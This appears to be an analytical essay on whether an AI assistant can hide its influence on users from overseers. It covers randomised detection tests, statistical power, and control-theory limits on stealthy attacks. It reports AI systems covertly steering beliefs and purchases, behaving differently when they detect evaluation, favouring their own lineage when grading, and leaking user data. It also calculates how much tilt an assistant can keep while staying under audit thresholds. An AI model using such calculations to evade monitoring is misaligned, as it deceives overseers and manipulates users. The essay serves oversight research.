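# The trade-off between influence and detection when an AI hides its effects on users

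## Influence on users and how it is detected

People use AI assistants, chat programs built on large language models, to draft letters, compare products and think through political questions. An assistant that helps with these tasks can also change their outcome. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK's AI Security Institute, defined influence as getting a person to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not. Influence in this sense is the difference between what users believe, write or choose with the assistant and what they would have with a reference assistant or with none.

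Suppose a city proposes to charge drivers for entering its centre, and residents use an assistant to write their comments to the council. The assistant favours the charge by putting the supporting arguments first, giving them more room, and describing the objections accurately but flatly. Of every 100 residents who write with it, 56 send in a supportive comment, compared with 50 of every 100 who use the same model under a neutral prompt. The assistant's influence is six percentage points. Residents can't detect this influence from their own comments, because they never see what they would have written otherwise.

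The figures are invented, but a real experiment used a similar set-up. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model, which the researchers had prompted to argue for one side. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided writers to argue that social media is good. In a survey after the task, 45% of them also said that social media was good for society, against 35% of those who had written alone. The researchers deliberately gave the assistant a strong lean, so these results show what an opinionated assistant can do but are little evidence of what an ordinary one does.

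### Three places to look

Asking users is the easiest way to detect influence, but it worked badly in the social media experiment. Among people whose own view matched the assistant's, 10% noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose view it contradicted.

Users who check the text before sending it may not correct much either. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes a study in which 1,501 UK adults gave their opinions on political propositions and then received an AI-written paragraph to edit until it reflected their view. They edited it only 23% of the time, and most edits were minor. Many may have been content with the paragraph, but if a paragraph is slanted, editing at that rate will leave most of the slant in place.

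Self-reports can also overstate influence. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that people may be wrong about how a system works, and that asking them whether it changed their behaviour can itself nudge them towards answering yes.

Influence is covert when a person who takes the assistant's words at face value would not notice it. This follows the definition in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), which applies it to value leakage, where a model's own values shift its answers against the user's explicit or implied wishes. Covert influence need not involve a false statement. In the congestion charge example, every sentence the assistant writes could be true.

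A reviewer can read the assistant's text directly for pressure or slant, but suspicious passages are a poor guide to how much the assistant influences users. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. A model argued for one side of a question in public policy, finance or health. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative techniques and gave the other only the goal. On public policy, an automated judge found manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in 30.3% of the first version's responses and 8.8% of the second's. Both versions changed people's beliefs more than a set of printed arguments did, with no significant difference between the two versions. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less change of belief.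 In finance, the version told to manipulate did strengthen existing beliefs more, so manipulative cues give some indication of influence, but a reviewer who counts them could easily clear the more effective assistant.

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not reveal a slant in the answer. Betley and colleagues report models that write in their reasoning that they will give an unbiased estimate, yet shift their estimates towards whichever number benefits a good cause.

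The remaining method, outcome measurement, examines what users end up believing or doing. It works best with random assignment, where chance decides which residents get the leaning assistant and which get the neutral one. The two groups then resemble each other, on average, in age, prior opinion, patience and everything else, so any difference in their comments comes from either the assistant or luck. This method can detect influence even if nobody notices it and the text looks normal. Gausen calls randomised trials with human participants the gold standard for this reason. Tests of the model's text alone can detect a persuasive argument, but how much it influences a reader depends on who they are, what they already thought, and how long the exchange lasts.

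*Exploring the Impact of AI Value Alignment in Collaborative Ideation* (Guo, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2024) is an early illustration, now mostly of historical interest. In the study, 180 people brainstormed solutions to practical problems that touched on economic policy, automation or the structure of organisations. Each person worked once alone and once with an assistant built on GPT-4. Prompts gave the assistant values at one end of a scale ("pro"), at the other end ("con"), or in the middle. GPT-4 then scored the finished ideas from 0 to 10 for the values they expressed. Three human raters checked a sample of the economic ideas and largely agreed with its scores.

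| Condition | Average value score of the ideas |
|---|---|
| "Pro" assistant | 7.49 |
| No assistant | 5.91 |
| Neutral assistant | 5.51 |
| "Con" assistant | 3.65 |

Participants' ideas came to reflect the assistant's values, but how influenced people felt did not correlate with how far their ideas had moved. The sessions lasted about five minutes and nobody had a stake in the problems, so some participants may have accepted the assistant's suggestions because they were short of time. The scores also measure written ideas, which are easier to change than convictions.

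A larger experiment with much newer models also found that a chatbot can influence people without most of them noticing, this time in their purchases. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, secretly marked a random fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 people choose a book from it. When an ordinary search page listed the sponsored books first, 22.4% of people picked one, compared with 61.2% when a chatbot was instructed to promote them. Only 22.3% of the chatbot's users reported any bias.

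### From a tilt to the assistant's values

Guo and colleagues knew what values their assistants had because they had written them into the prompts. Anyone studying a commercial assistant has to start from the bias and infer its cause. A randomised comparison can establish that the assistant moved people towards the congestion charge, but not why the assistant favoured it. The company that deployed the assistant might have asked for that bias, or the training text might have contained more and better arguments for such charges. Jakesch and colleagues note that a language model can be opinionated by accident.

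If the assistant also leans towards bus lanes, higher fuel taxes and fewer parking spaces, however the user words the request, a general preference for cleaner air over drivers' convenience starts to explain its answers better than a series of separate accidents would. Betley and colleagues use the word "values" for preferences that reflect a general principle. They identify values either by asking the model what it prefers or by checking how well a supposed value explains its behaviour, and they warn that both methods can attribute a value wrongly. A value that explains answers in one setting also may not govern the model's behaviour in another.

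A lack of tilt is even harder to interpret. An assistant that treats both sides of the congestion charge alike may be keeping its values out of its answers, or it may have no preference about congestion charges. In that case, the test doesn't show how it would treat an issue on which it has a preference.

### Baselines and statistical tests

Every figure for influence depends on the baseline it is measured against. The usual baselines are no assistant, another model, or the same model under a neutral prompt, and each measures something different. In the brainstorming study, the "pro" assistant raised scores by 1.98 points compared with the neutral assistant and by 1.58 compared with no assistant. If the baseline is another assistant with the same lean towards the charge, the measured influence is zero, however strong the lean is.

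Users' own earlier views make a poor baseline. People change their minds without any manipulation, as Carroll and colleagues observe, and many of the changes are good for them. Someone who reads the news, for example, should end up with different beliefs. The DeepMind experiments instead used a baseline group that read cards, but the cards' arguments also favoured one side, and in the health experiments they were unusually persuasive. On one measure, the model without manipulative instructions was less influential than the cards. Akbulut and colleagues accept that strong baselines may explain part of the difference between domains.

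Even after the baseline is fixed, groups can differ by chance. Two groups of 400 residents will rarely send in exactly the same share of supportive comments, even if both use the same assistant. A statistical test therefore starts with a null hypothesis, the assumption that the condition makes no difference to the outcome, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. If that would happen less than 5% of the time, a common threshold, the test flags the gap.

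At the conventional 5% threshold, about one in every twenty tests of a harmless assistant raises a false alarm, that is, a flag raised when the null hypothesis is true. Akbulut and colleagues ran 24 tests of this sort across their three domains. Without a correction, they could have expected about one false alarm even if nothing had any effect, so they adjusted their results for the number of tests.

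A test can also miss a real effect. Power is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size. Jakesch and colleagues chose their sample size for a power of 80%, based on the effects they had seen in pilot studies, and so accepted a one-in-five chance of missing an effect that large. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect that a test detects with a stated power, usually 80%. Larger groups reduce this minimum, at a rate given by the formulas in the next part of the argument.

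Salvi and colleagues planned for about 400 people in each condition in order to detect a difference of roughly 10 percentage points. When a chatbot placed sponsored books first but made no attempt to persuade, 26.8% of people picked one, 4.4 points more than with the search page. The difference was not statistically significant, but an experiment of that size could easily have missed an effect of 4.4 points, so the result does not show that the chatbot had no more influence than the search page. The congestion charge assistant's influence could go undetected for the same reason. With 400 residents in each group and a 5% significance threshold, a test would detect its six-point tilt only about 40% of the time.

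### What concealment means

Influence is covert if users would not notice it. In the argument that follows, influence is concealed if it is made smaller or distributed differently so that the test does not flag it. For example, an assistant could cut its tilt from six points to two, or it could keep the full tilt for a few users or occasions and otherwise treat users evenly, in which case an average over all users would show little.

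An AI can come to influence users in ways that are hard to detect without anyone intending it. Carroll and colleagues describe how systems can pick up manipulative behaviour in training, either by imitating human text that contains it or because it earns clicks and approval. If developers then test each version for influence and keep only those that pass, any influence that remains is of a kind the test misses. Ordinary training may do little to remove it because, as Betley and colleagues note, a single answer does not show how the answer would have differed under other conditions.

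A model could also conceal its influence strategically, by working out how the test operates and planning around it. It is difficult to establish whether a given system plans in this sense, and Carroll and colleagues found no agreed method for doing so.

Whoever deploys an assistant can also hide its influence deliberately. Salvi and colleagues tested a version of this by instructing their chatbots to promote the sponsored books while hiding that they were doing so. The share of people who reported bias fell from 22.3% to 14.6%, and the share who picked a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7%. That second share was still 18.3 points higher than among people who used the search page, well beyond the 10-point difference the experiment could detect, and comparing the groups easily revealed the effect.

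## Why hiding influence seems to mean giving it up

When Salvi and colleagues told their chatbots to hide the promotion, fewer shoppers noticed it. But the researchers were counting purchases, which are what a sponsor pays for. Without the instruction to hide, the chatbots raised the share of people picking a sponsored book by 38.8 percentage points compared with the search page. An experiment of the same size would probably have detected even a quarter of that effect, so a chatbot could avoid detection by this measure only by selling far fewer sponsored books.

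The same reasoning applies to any assistant whose influence on users is itself the harm. The literature has no standard statement of it, but five premises are enough to reconstruct it:

1. The harm is the change in what users believe, write or choose.
2. The overseer, meaning whoever checks the assistant, measures that same change.
3. The users and moments that the overseer measures are representative of all those the assistant affects.
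4. The baseline is sound, so it shows what users would have done without the influence.
5. Harm grows roughly in proportion to the change.

If all five hold, an assistant that keeps the measured change below the detection level also keeps the harm small, so it can hide its influence only by giving up most of it.

Suppose 100,000 residents use the assistant to write to the council about the congestion charge. A six-point tilt adds 6,000 supportive comments. If the assistant cuts its tilt to two points to pass a test, it adds 2,000. Under premises 1 and 2, the overseer can treat the measured tilt as a measure of harm, and under premise 3, the test result also applies to residents who weren't in the test. Because the baseline is sound (premise 4), the comparison doesn't hide part of the tilt. By premise 5, a third of the tilt does about a third of the harm.

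### What the premises require

Premise 1 allows some changes in users to be harmless. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that chooses the order of maths exercises, which would be useless if it didn't change students' beliefs. The argument requires only that any harm comes through the change, so that a small change can do only a little harm. A large change may also do little harm. In the book experiment, people the chatbots had steered were about as likely as everyone else to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. After the researchers revealed the promotion, the share who kept their book fell by only about five points. Measured influence can therefore overstate the harm, which is safer than understating it.

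Premise 2 fails if the overseer measures something that merely resembles influence, so the overseer has to measure changes in the users themselves. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask a chatbot for everyday advice. Some versions of the chatbot had a hidden aim, such as making users more dependent on it. The researchers rated the conversations with four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion, and the ratings did not correlate with how far people's beliefs had moved. Language models that predicted the belief change directly did better, with correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, but some consistently guessed too high or too low.

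Hiding influence from users can make it easier to detect with this measurement, because people may change their beliefs more when they don't notice the tactics. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot tried to move people towards a negative belief. People moved 3.3 points on a 100-point scale when its manipulative tactics were disclosed during the conversation, and 15.3 points when they weren't. Keeping users unaware made the chatbot much more influential in that setting, but all of the added influence also appeared in the belief ratings. Disclosure doesn't always work this well. When Salvi and colleagues labelled the sponsored books and warned people about the promotion, 55.5% still picked one, and the drop from 61.2% was small enough to be chance.

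An average can also miss changes that cancel out. If the assistant pushed drivers six points away from the charge and an equal number of cyclists six points towards it, the overall share of supportive comments would stay the same. To detect these shifts, the overseer would have to compare drivers with drivers and cyclists with cyclists.

Premise 3 is in trouble if the assistant behaves differently when someone is testing it. Betley and colleagues found that adding a note to the prompt saying that it was an evaluation reduced value leakage on average. How much an assistant can exploit such cues depends on how much they reveal. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, derives a limit for the case where testing and ordinary use are equally likely:

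$$V \le \sqrt{2I}$$

Here *V* is the total variation distance between the assistant's responses under test and in ordinary use, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two settings. *I* is the mutual information between the assistant's input and the setting, which measures how much the input reveals about whether the assistant is being tested. If the input reveals nothing, *I* is zero and the assistant must behave the same way in both settings.

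Weak cues about whether it is being measured don't help an assistant hide much of its influence. Suppose it favours the congestion charge only when the cues suggest that nobody is measuring, and the cues are right 55% of the time in either setting. It then favours the charge with 55% of the unmeasured residents and 45% of the measured ones, so its six-point tilt becomes 3.3 points outside the test and 2.7 inside it. With cues that are right 95% of the time, the figures are 5.7 and 0.3, so the test misses almost all of the tilt. An overseer can keep the cues weak by measuring a random sample of ordinary conversations.

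Choosing a sound baseline is partly a matter of judgement. For systems that recommend content, Carroll and colleagues list several possible meanings of "no system", including random recommendations, a competitor's system and no platform at all. If the chosen baseline shares the assistant's lean, the assistant can pass without giving up any influence.

Premise 5 is easiest to accept when each changed decision does about the same damage. If a sponsor's book costs every misled buyer five dollars, halving the number of misled buyers halves the total loss. In public decisions, the damage often isn't proportional to the number of people influenced, because a council that counts comments may either ignore a small majority or act on it.

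### A harm that an assistant can hide for free

Suppose a different assistant gives residents neutral help with their comments but secretly sends their names, addresses and incomes to a data broker. Fifty of every 100 residents support the charge, the same as with the baseline model. An overseer could compare the choices of a million residents and find no difference, even while the assistant does as much damage as it can. Premise 1 fails because the harm comes from who receives the data and doesn't depend on the residents' choices, so better sampling or a better baseline wouldn't help.

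Real assistants have sent out users' data without needing to change users' choices. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular AI assistants that run as browser extensions. One of them, Merlin, collected what users typed into web forms, including a social security number entered on a US tax website, and passed users' queries to Google Analytics. The researchers found this by inspecting network traffic. Several of the assistants also used what they inferred about a user to personalise their answers, so data collection can leave some trace in the answers. But more harmful collection needn't leave a larger trace, since an assistant can pass on a medical record without using it in a reply.

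An overseer who inspects traffic partly restores the trade-off, because an assistant that sends less data to avoid notice also leaks less. But the trade-off is weaker than it is for influence, because even a small leak can do serious damage. A social security number, for example, takes up no more space than a harmless setting.

### An earlier link between impact and detection

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) connected harm with detectability in a more general setting. They proposed penalising the impact of a very powerful AI that pursues a simple goal, such as making paperclips, by transforming the world. One of their measures of impact was how easily someone could tell afterwards whether the AI had been switched on. They compared this to a 19th-century Londoner who left no record at all. If nobody can now tell whether this person existed, he or she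 probably had very little impact. Formally, an idealised reasoner receives a growing random sample of all the facts about the future. The smaller the sample the reasoner needs before the evidence favours "on" or "off" by more than ten to one, the greater the AI's impact.

A measure this broad could register a data leak, because the leaked data leaves traces somewhere. But one version of the proposal exempts the content of messages from the penalty, because a coherent message already reveals that the AI is on. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that this content can still be very dangerous, and it is how an assistant influences its users. Their proposal is a precedent for tying harm to detectability, but it doesn't establish the argument about users. Six years later, Naiff and Goel's (2023) review of such proposals, *Low-impact agency*, still described a formal definition of low impact as elusive.

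### Where the premises are weakest

The argument about users also has gaps, mostly about how well the measurements cover real use and whether harm stays proportional to the change.

| Difficulty | Premises it attacks |
|---|---|
| Rare nudges at high-stakes moments | Representative measurement (3), because a test may contain few such moments; proportional harm (5), because one changed decision can do great damage |
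| Slow drift in users' views or habits | Representative measurement (3), because a short test covers only the beginning; proportional harm (5), because steps that are harmless alone can add up |
| Close collective decisions | Proportional harm (5), because a very small shift can reverse the result |
| Gaps in coverage | Measuring the harmful change (2) and representative measurement (3), because the overseer never looks at some outcomes or some users |

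In the first three cases, the assistant might pass a test that is run honestly and competently while still doing serious harm. Gaps in coverage are a more ordinary problem, and an overseer can often close them, though doing so has drawbacks.

### What a clean result leaves unknown

If the premises hold and a very large test finds no tilt on the congestion charge, the overseer can conclude that the assistant's influence on these residents is at most a point or so, whatever its values are. But the overseer learns little about those values, since the assistant may be holding back or may have no preference.

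The same ambiguity affects comparisons between models. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that an estimate on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause. A model that ignored the threshold would land on that side about half the time. The most biased models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, landed there about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%. GPT-5.6 may be better at keeping its values out of its estimates, but Betley and colleagues point out that GPT models may instead have weaker preferences about the donation.

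In another of their tests, coding agents graded answers that one model had written but that were labelled as the work of several. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored answers labelled Claude Opus 3 higher than those labelled GPT-4o. When the researchers added an instruction to grade fairly, the bias disappeared. There is little reason to think that one sentence removed the cause of the bias, but an overseer who tested the agent only with that instruction would have found nothing wrong.

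Santos-Grueiro proves a general version of this point. If two models with different values behave identically in every situation a test covers and differently elsewhere, no analysis of the test results can tell them apart, however much data the overseer collects. The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the assumption that such a pair exists. To show that the assumption is realistic, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model that complied when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and behaved differently when the prompt did so indirectly.

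The effects of human influence campaigns can fall far short of their aims. Russia's Internet Research Agency set out to influence Americans on Twitter before the 2016 election. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. That finding doesn't show that the agency had no political aims.

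Asking the model about its values helps only a little. An overseer can choose topics on which the model states a strong preference, which makes indifference a less likely explanation if a test finds no influence. But a model's account of its own answers is weak evidence. In an online discussion of their paper, Betley and colleagues accept that a model that denies bias in its reasoning may be hiding the influence or may have no access to it.

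If the overseer only wants to limit present harm, not knowing the assistant's values matters fairly little. It matters much more if a company uses the clean result to justify giving the assistant work that nobody measures, because an assistant that held back because of the test would have no reason to hold back there.

### How much "largely" concedes

Even a good test misses influence below some level, so an assistant never has to give up all its influence to hide it. The share it can keep depends on how that level compares with the influence it would have without hiding. Salvi and colleagues' experiment could detect effects of about 10 points, roughly a quarter of what the chatbots achieved when they weren't hiding the promotion. To escape detection in such an experiment, a chatbot would have to give up at least three-quarters of its effect, and more to escape reliably.

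The congestion charge assistant, by contrast, can keep all of its influence and still expect to pass, because a test with 400 residents in each group would miss its six-point tilt more often than not. An assistant has to give up influence to hide only when the test is likely to detect the influence it would otherwise have, so the argument applies more strongly to a powerful persuader than to one with a mild slant.

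The remaining influence may also be large in absolute terms. A two-point tilt is a third of the original six, but among a million residents it adds 20,000 supportive comments. Control theorists have studied a similar problem in tampering with automatic systems. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) derives the most damage an attacker can do while staying hard to detect. For an assistant, the corresponding limit depends most on how many users the overseer compares.

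## How much influence can stay undetected

The difference between an assistant's replies and the baseline's limits how much the assistant can influence users. The number of users the overseer compares determines how far below that limit the assistant must stay to go undetected.

### A ceiling from the replies

Suppose the assistant sends 94 of every 100 residents the same draft the baseline model would have sent, and sends the other six a more favourable one. Those six drafts can change at most six comments, however persuasive they are, so the assistant's influence can't exceed six percentage points.

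A similar limit holds for any assistant and any baseline. Let *d* be the total variation distance between their replies, the largest gap in any event's probability. If the overseer scores each user's outcome between *a* and *b*, then

$$|\text{average with the assistant} - \text{average with the baseline}| \le (b-a)\,d$$

Compared with the baseline, the assistant makes some replies more likely and others less likely, shifting a total probability of *d* from one group to the other. The shift has the largest effect if it moves users from the lowest score, *a*, to the highest, *b*, so the influence is at most *d*(*b* − *a*). If a comment scores 1 when it supports the charge and 0 otherwise, a distance of *d* = 0.06 allows an influence of up to six percentage points.

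The inequality also gives the minimum distance needed to produce a measured effect. Guo and colleagues measured a 1.98-point gap between their "pro" and neutral assistants on a scale from 0 to 10. If that figure is right, the distance between the two assistants' output was at least 1.98/10, or about 0.2.

The limit holds even though residents differ in their opinions and in how carefully they read. *Testing probability distributions using conditional samples* (2012) states the reason, the data-processing inequality. Applying the same function to two distributions can never increase the distance between them, even if the function is partly random. Here the function is the resident, who reads a draft, perhaps edits it, and sends it. Residents don't know which assistant wrote the draft, so they can't add a difference that the drafts don't contain. The same reasoning applies to the whole transcript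 of a longer conversation. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (2020) reaches a related result for news feeds. If a platform's algorithm passes the proposed audit, then as the amount of content grows, a user's decisions after seeing one feed become indistinguishable from those the same user would make after seeing a comparison feed.

For free text, the ceiling on influence is usually too high to be useful. Two language models rarely write the same paragraph word for word, so the distance between their replies is close to 1 even if neither favours the charge, and a distance of 1 puts no limit on influence. The ceiling is useful when the assistant departs from the baseline only occasionally, or when its output is short, such as the name of one book out of ten.

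The data-processing inequality also means that comments can't contain more information about which assistant a resident used than the drafts and conversations behind them. An ideal test of that text would therefore be at least as good as a test of outcomes. But an ideal test requires the probability of every possible reply under both assistants, and nobody knows which of the many differences in wording affect readers. Measuring outcomes doesn't require knowing this, because the outcomes already reflect how users responded to the wording.

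### How evidence accumulates

An overseer can learn very little from one comment. For the best possible test, the chance of a false alarm plus the chance of a miss equals 1 − *d*, as Yu, Wei and Luo (2020) explain in *Total Variation Distance Based Performance Analysis of Covert Communication over AWGN Channels*. With a six-point tilt and a single comment, this sum is at least 0.94, barely better than the 1 an overseer would get by guessing. The paper is about hidden radio transmissions, where the amount a sender can hide grows only with the square root of the number of transmissions.

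To work out what many comments reveal, statisticians use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, because it adds up over independent observations and total variation distance doesn't. For one comment under the six-point tilt it is

$$0.56\ln\frac{0.56}{0.50}+0.44\ln\frac{0.44}{0.50}\approx 0.0072$$

so for *n* comments it is about 0.0072*n*. Pinsker's inequality converts it back into a limit on total variation distance. *Statistical Windows in Testing for the Initial Distribution* (2018) puts the two facts together:

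$$d_n \le \sqrt{\frac{n\,D}{2}}$$

Here *D* is the divergence for one observation and *d<sub>n</sub>* is the distance for *n* observations. With 50 comments, *d<sub>n</sub>* is at most 0.42, so the false-alarm and miss rates of any test add up to at least 0.58. For a test with 5% false alarms and 80% power (a 20% miss rate), the sum is 0.25. Such a test needs a distance of at least 0.75, which requires at least 156 comments.

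That number is a minimum, and a standard test that compares the comments with a known 50% baseline needs about 540. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) notes that Pinsker's inequality rules nothing out once the total divergence reaches 2. Here, that happens at about 277 comments. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality still gives a limit beyond that point.

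More importantly, when the assistant reduces its tilt, the evidence against it falls much faster than its influence does. When about half of residents support the charge, the divergence is roughly twice the square of the tilt. If the assistant cuts its tilt from six points to three, it loses half its influence, but each comment contains only a quarter as much evidence, so the overseer needs four times as many comments to detect the tilt. If the assistant cuts its tilt to a tenth of the original, the overseer needs a hundred times as many.

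### What a test of a given size can detect

In practice, the overseer rarely knows the baseline exactly and has to estimate it from a second group of users. With *n* users in each group, the minimum detectable effect is

$$\text{MDE} = (1.96+0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \approx 2.80\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, a measure of how much users differ from one another. The rest of the expression, σ√(2/*n*), is the standard error, the typical size of a gap that arises by luck. A test with 5% false alarms flags a gap larger than 1.96 standard errors in either direction. To exceed that threshold 80% of the time, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. *Powerful Switchback Experiments* (2026) gives the general formula, in which the same multiplier applies to the standard error of whatever experiment the overseer runs.

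For a yes/no outcome near 50%, σ is 0.5. The overseer can detect a tilt of 8.9 points with two groups of 500 residents, or 4.4 points with two groups of 2,000. Detecting the six-point tilt with 80% power takes about 1,090 residents in each group. The smallest detectable shifts in published experiments cover a similar range. In *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), which measures how narratives affect approval decisions, the smallest detectable shift was about 44 points with 20 trials per condition and about 2 points with all 14,618 trials combined.

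An overseer can detect smaller effects without recruiting more people by adjusting for characteristics it already knows. The formula in *Designing Randomized Experiments to Predict Unit-Specific Treatment Effects* (2023) includes the share of the variation that such characteristics explain. If residents' earlier opinions explain half the variation in their comments, adjusting for those opinions lowers the minimum detectable effect as much as doubling both groups would. With 2,000 residents in each group, it falls from 4.4 points to 3.1.

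Counting conversations instead of people overstates how much information a test has. If 2,000 residents each have ten conversations with the assistant, and the outcomes of one person's conversations have a correlation of 0.5, the 20,000 conversations contain about as much information as 3,600 independent ones. *Powerful Switchback Experiments* warns that a test may be even less reliable if some clusters of observations are much larger than others.

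### The influence that remains

If an assistant kept its tilt just below the minimum detectable effect, the test would flag it almost 80% of the time, and at half that effect, 29% of the time. The test flags a harmless assistant 5% of the time, so suppose the leaning assistant accepts at most a 10% chance of being flagged. Its residual influence is the largest tilt it can keep within that limit.

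For a true tilt *t* and a standard error *s*, the chance of a flag is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{t}{s}-1.96\right)+\Phi\!\left(-\frac{t}{s}-1.96\right)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. The second term is the chance that luck produces a significant gap in the wrong direction. *A Generalized Approach to Power Analysis for Local Average Treatment Effects* (2016) points out that this term is negligible at conventional levels of power. It matters slightly here because the power is so low. Setting the sum to 10% gives a tilt of about 0.65 standard errors, or 23% of the minimum detectable effect.

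| Users in each group | Minimum detectable effect (points) | Residual influence (points) | Net changed answers among 100 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 million |
| 2,000 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 million |
| 50,000 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 210,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 46,000 |

These figures support the argument when influence is measured as a share of what the assistant could otherwise achieve. An assistant with a six-point tilt has to give up about five-sixths of it against groups of 2,000. In an experiment the size of Salvi and colleagues', a bookselling chatbot with a 10% chance of being flagged could keep only about two of its 38.8 points.

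The argument is much weaker for the total number of answers changed. A one-point tilt among 100 million users changes about a million answers on balance, and an audit with 2,000 people in each group would miss it about nine times out of ten. At that same chance of being missed, an assistant can change about 0.46*N*/√*n* answers, where *N* is the number of users and *n* is the number of people in each audit group. If the number of users doubles and the audit stays the same size, the assistant can change twice as many answers without a higher chance of being caught.

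Reducing that total to a very low level requires very large groups. To limit it to 100,000 answers among 100 million users, the overseer needs about 213,000 users in each group. To limit it to 10,000, the overseer needs about 21 million in each, so the two groups together would include more than two-fifths of all users. A company that runs an assistant could randomise 213,000 users into each group using ordinary traffic. Outside researchers who recruit and pay participants can't get nearly that many. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, had about 10,000.

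The table also assumes a single outcome that the overseer chose in advance. Testing many outcomes at once requires a stricter threshold, which leaves more room for hidden influence. Rare outcomes can require far larger groups.

### A proven trade-off in control systems

In *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta prove a limit of this kind for a controller that sends commands to a physical process and receives noisy measurements back. An attacker replaces the commands, and the controller can apply any statistical test to the measurements to decide whether it is under attack.

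Bai and colleagues measure concealment by ε-stealthiness. An attack is ε-stealthy if, for every test that keeps its chance of missing the attack below some fixed level, the chance of a false alarm falls no faster in the long run than about *e*<sup>−ε*k*</sup>, where *k* is the number of measurements. A smaller ε means that evidence of the attack accumulates more slowly. They prove that an ε-stealthy attack adds at most ε per measurement, on average, to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the measurements with and without the attack.

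The damage is the extra squared error in the controller's estimates, relative to its normal prediction error. For a process with one measured output, they prove that

$$\text{extra error} \le g-1,\qquad\text{where } g = 1+2\varepsilon+\ln g \text{ and } g\ge 1$$

If ε is zero, *g* is 1, so an attack that leaves no statistical trace does no damage. The limit grows in proportion to ε for a very detectable attack, but the formula implies that it grows roughly with the square root of ε for a stealthy one. The extra error can be as much as 0.21 at ε = 0.01 and 0.02 at ε = 0.0001. An attacker who slows the evidence a hundredfold therefore reduces the maximum damage by only about nine-tenths. Similarly, when the congestion charge assistant cuts its tilt to a tenth, evidence of the tilt builds up about a hundred times more slowly.

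The proof covers linear processes that don't change over time and have independent, normally distributed noise. The controller estimates the state of the process with a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements. The attacker knows how the process works and what the normal commands are, but can't foresee the noise. In one class of systems, some attack reaches the limit.

Bai and colleagues also assume that the system has no "invariant zeros", which rules out attacks that change the state of the process without changing the measurements. The assistant that leaks residents' details to a data broker does its harm in just this way. Systems with gaps in their monitoring can be much worse off. *Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication* (2020) shows that in some unstable systems an attack can cause errors of any size without being detected.

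### What carries over to assistants

The link between detectability and divergence holds for any two distributions, including those of comments written with two different assistants. The result that an undetectable attack does no damage also applies to AI influence on users, provided the overseer measures the harmful change itself. The exact formula doesn't apply, because users aren't linear processes with known noise, and a change in people's beliefs isn't a squared estimation error.

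An attack with any ε above zero, however low, may still be caught eventually, because the definition limits only how fast evidence accumulates. Each comment from an assistant with a one-point tilt adds about 0.0002 to the divergence. If the baseline is known, the best test's false-alarm rate could then shrink by a factor of about 2.7 with every 5,000 comments. An overseer who measured a large share of the traffic would collect that many quickly.

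The assistant also has an advantage because its overseer has to estimate the baseline and may not know which topic to examine, whereas the controller knows in advance what normal measurements look like. *Distill to Detect* (2026) describes this imbalance for language models with hidden preferences. Whoever introduces the bias knows its topic and can check that the model appears unbiased on other topics, while the company that deploys the model has to search for the bias without knowing which prompts would reveal it.

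The paper's method trains a small add-on to reproduce the difference between the suspect model and its base model. This raised an automated auditing tool's detection rate from 37% to 70% for one type of bias and from 33% to 100% for another. An overseer with access to the base model can therefore narrow the search considerably. Without such help, the figures in the table are too optimistic, because they apply to an overseer who is already counting comments about the congestion charge.

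### Weighing influence against detection

The 10% limit on the chance of a flag was arbitrary. A more general approach is to weigh the benefit of influence against the downside of detection. A model that plans around the test could make this comparison, as could a company deciding how strongly its assistant should favour a sponsor.

Suppose the assistant gains one unit for each point of tilt and loses a fixed number of units if a test flags it. It can tilt by up to six points, faces one test with 2,000 users in each group, and keeps its gain even if flagged. The best tilt then depends on the size of the loss as follows.

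| Cost of a flag (units) | Best tilt (points) | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.0 | 97% |
| 6 | 1.7 | 19% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 5% |

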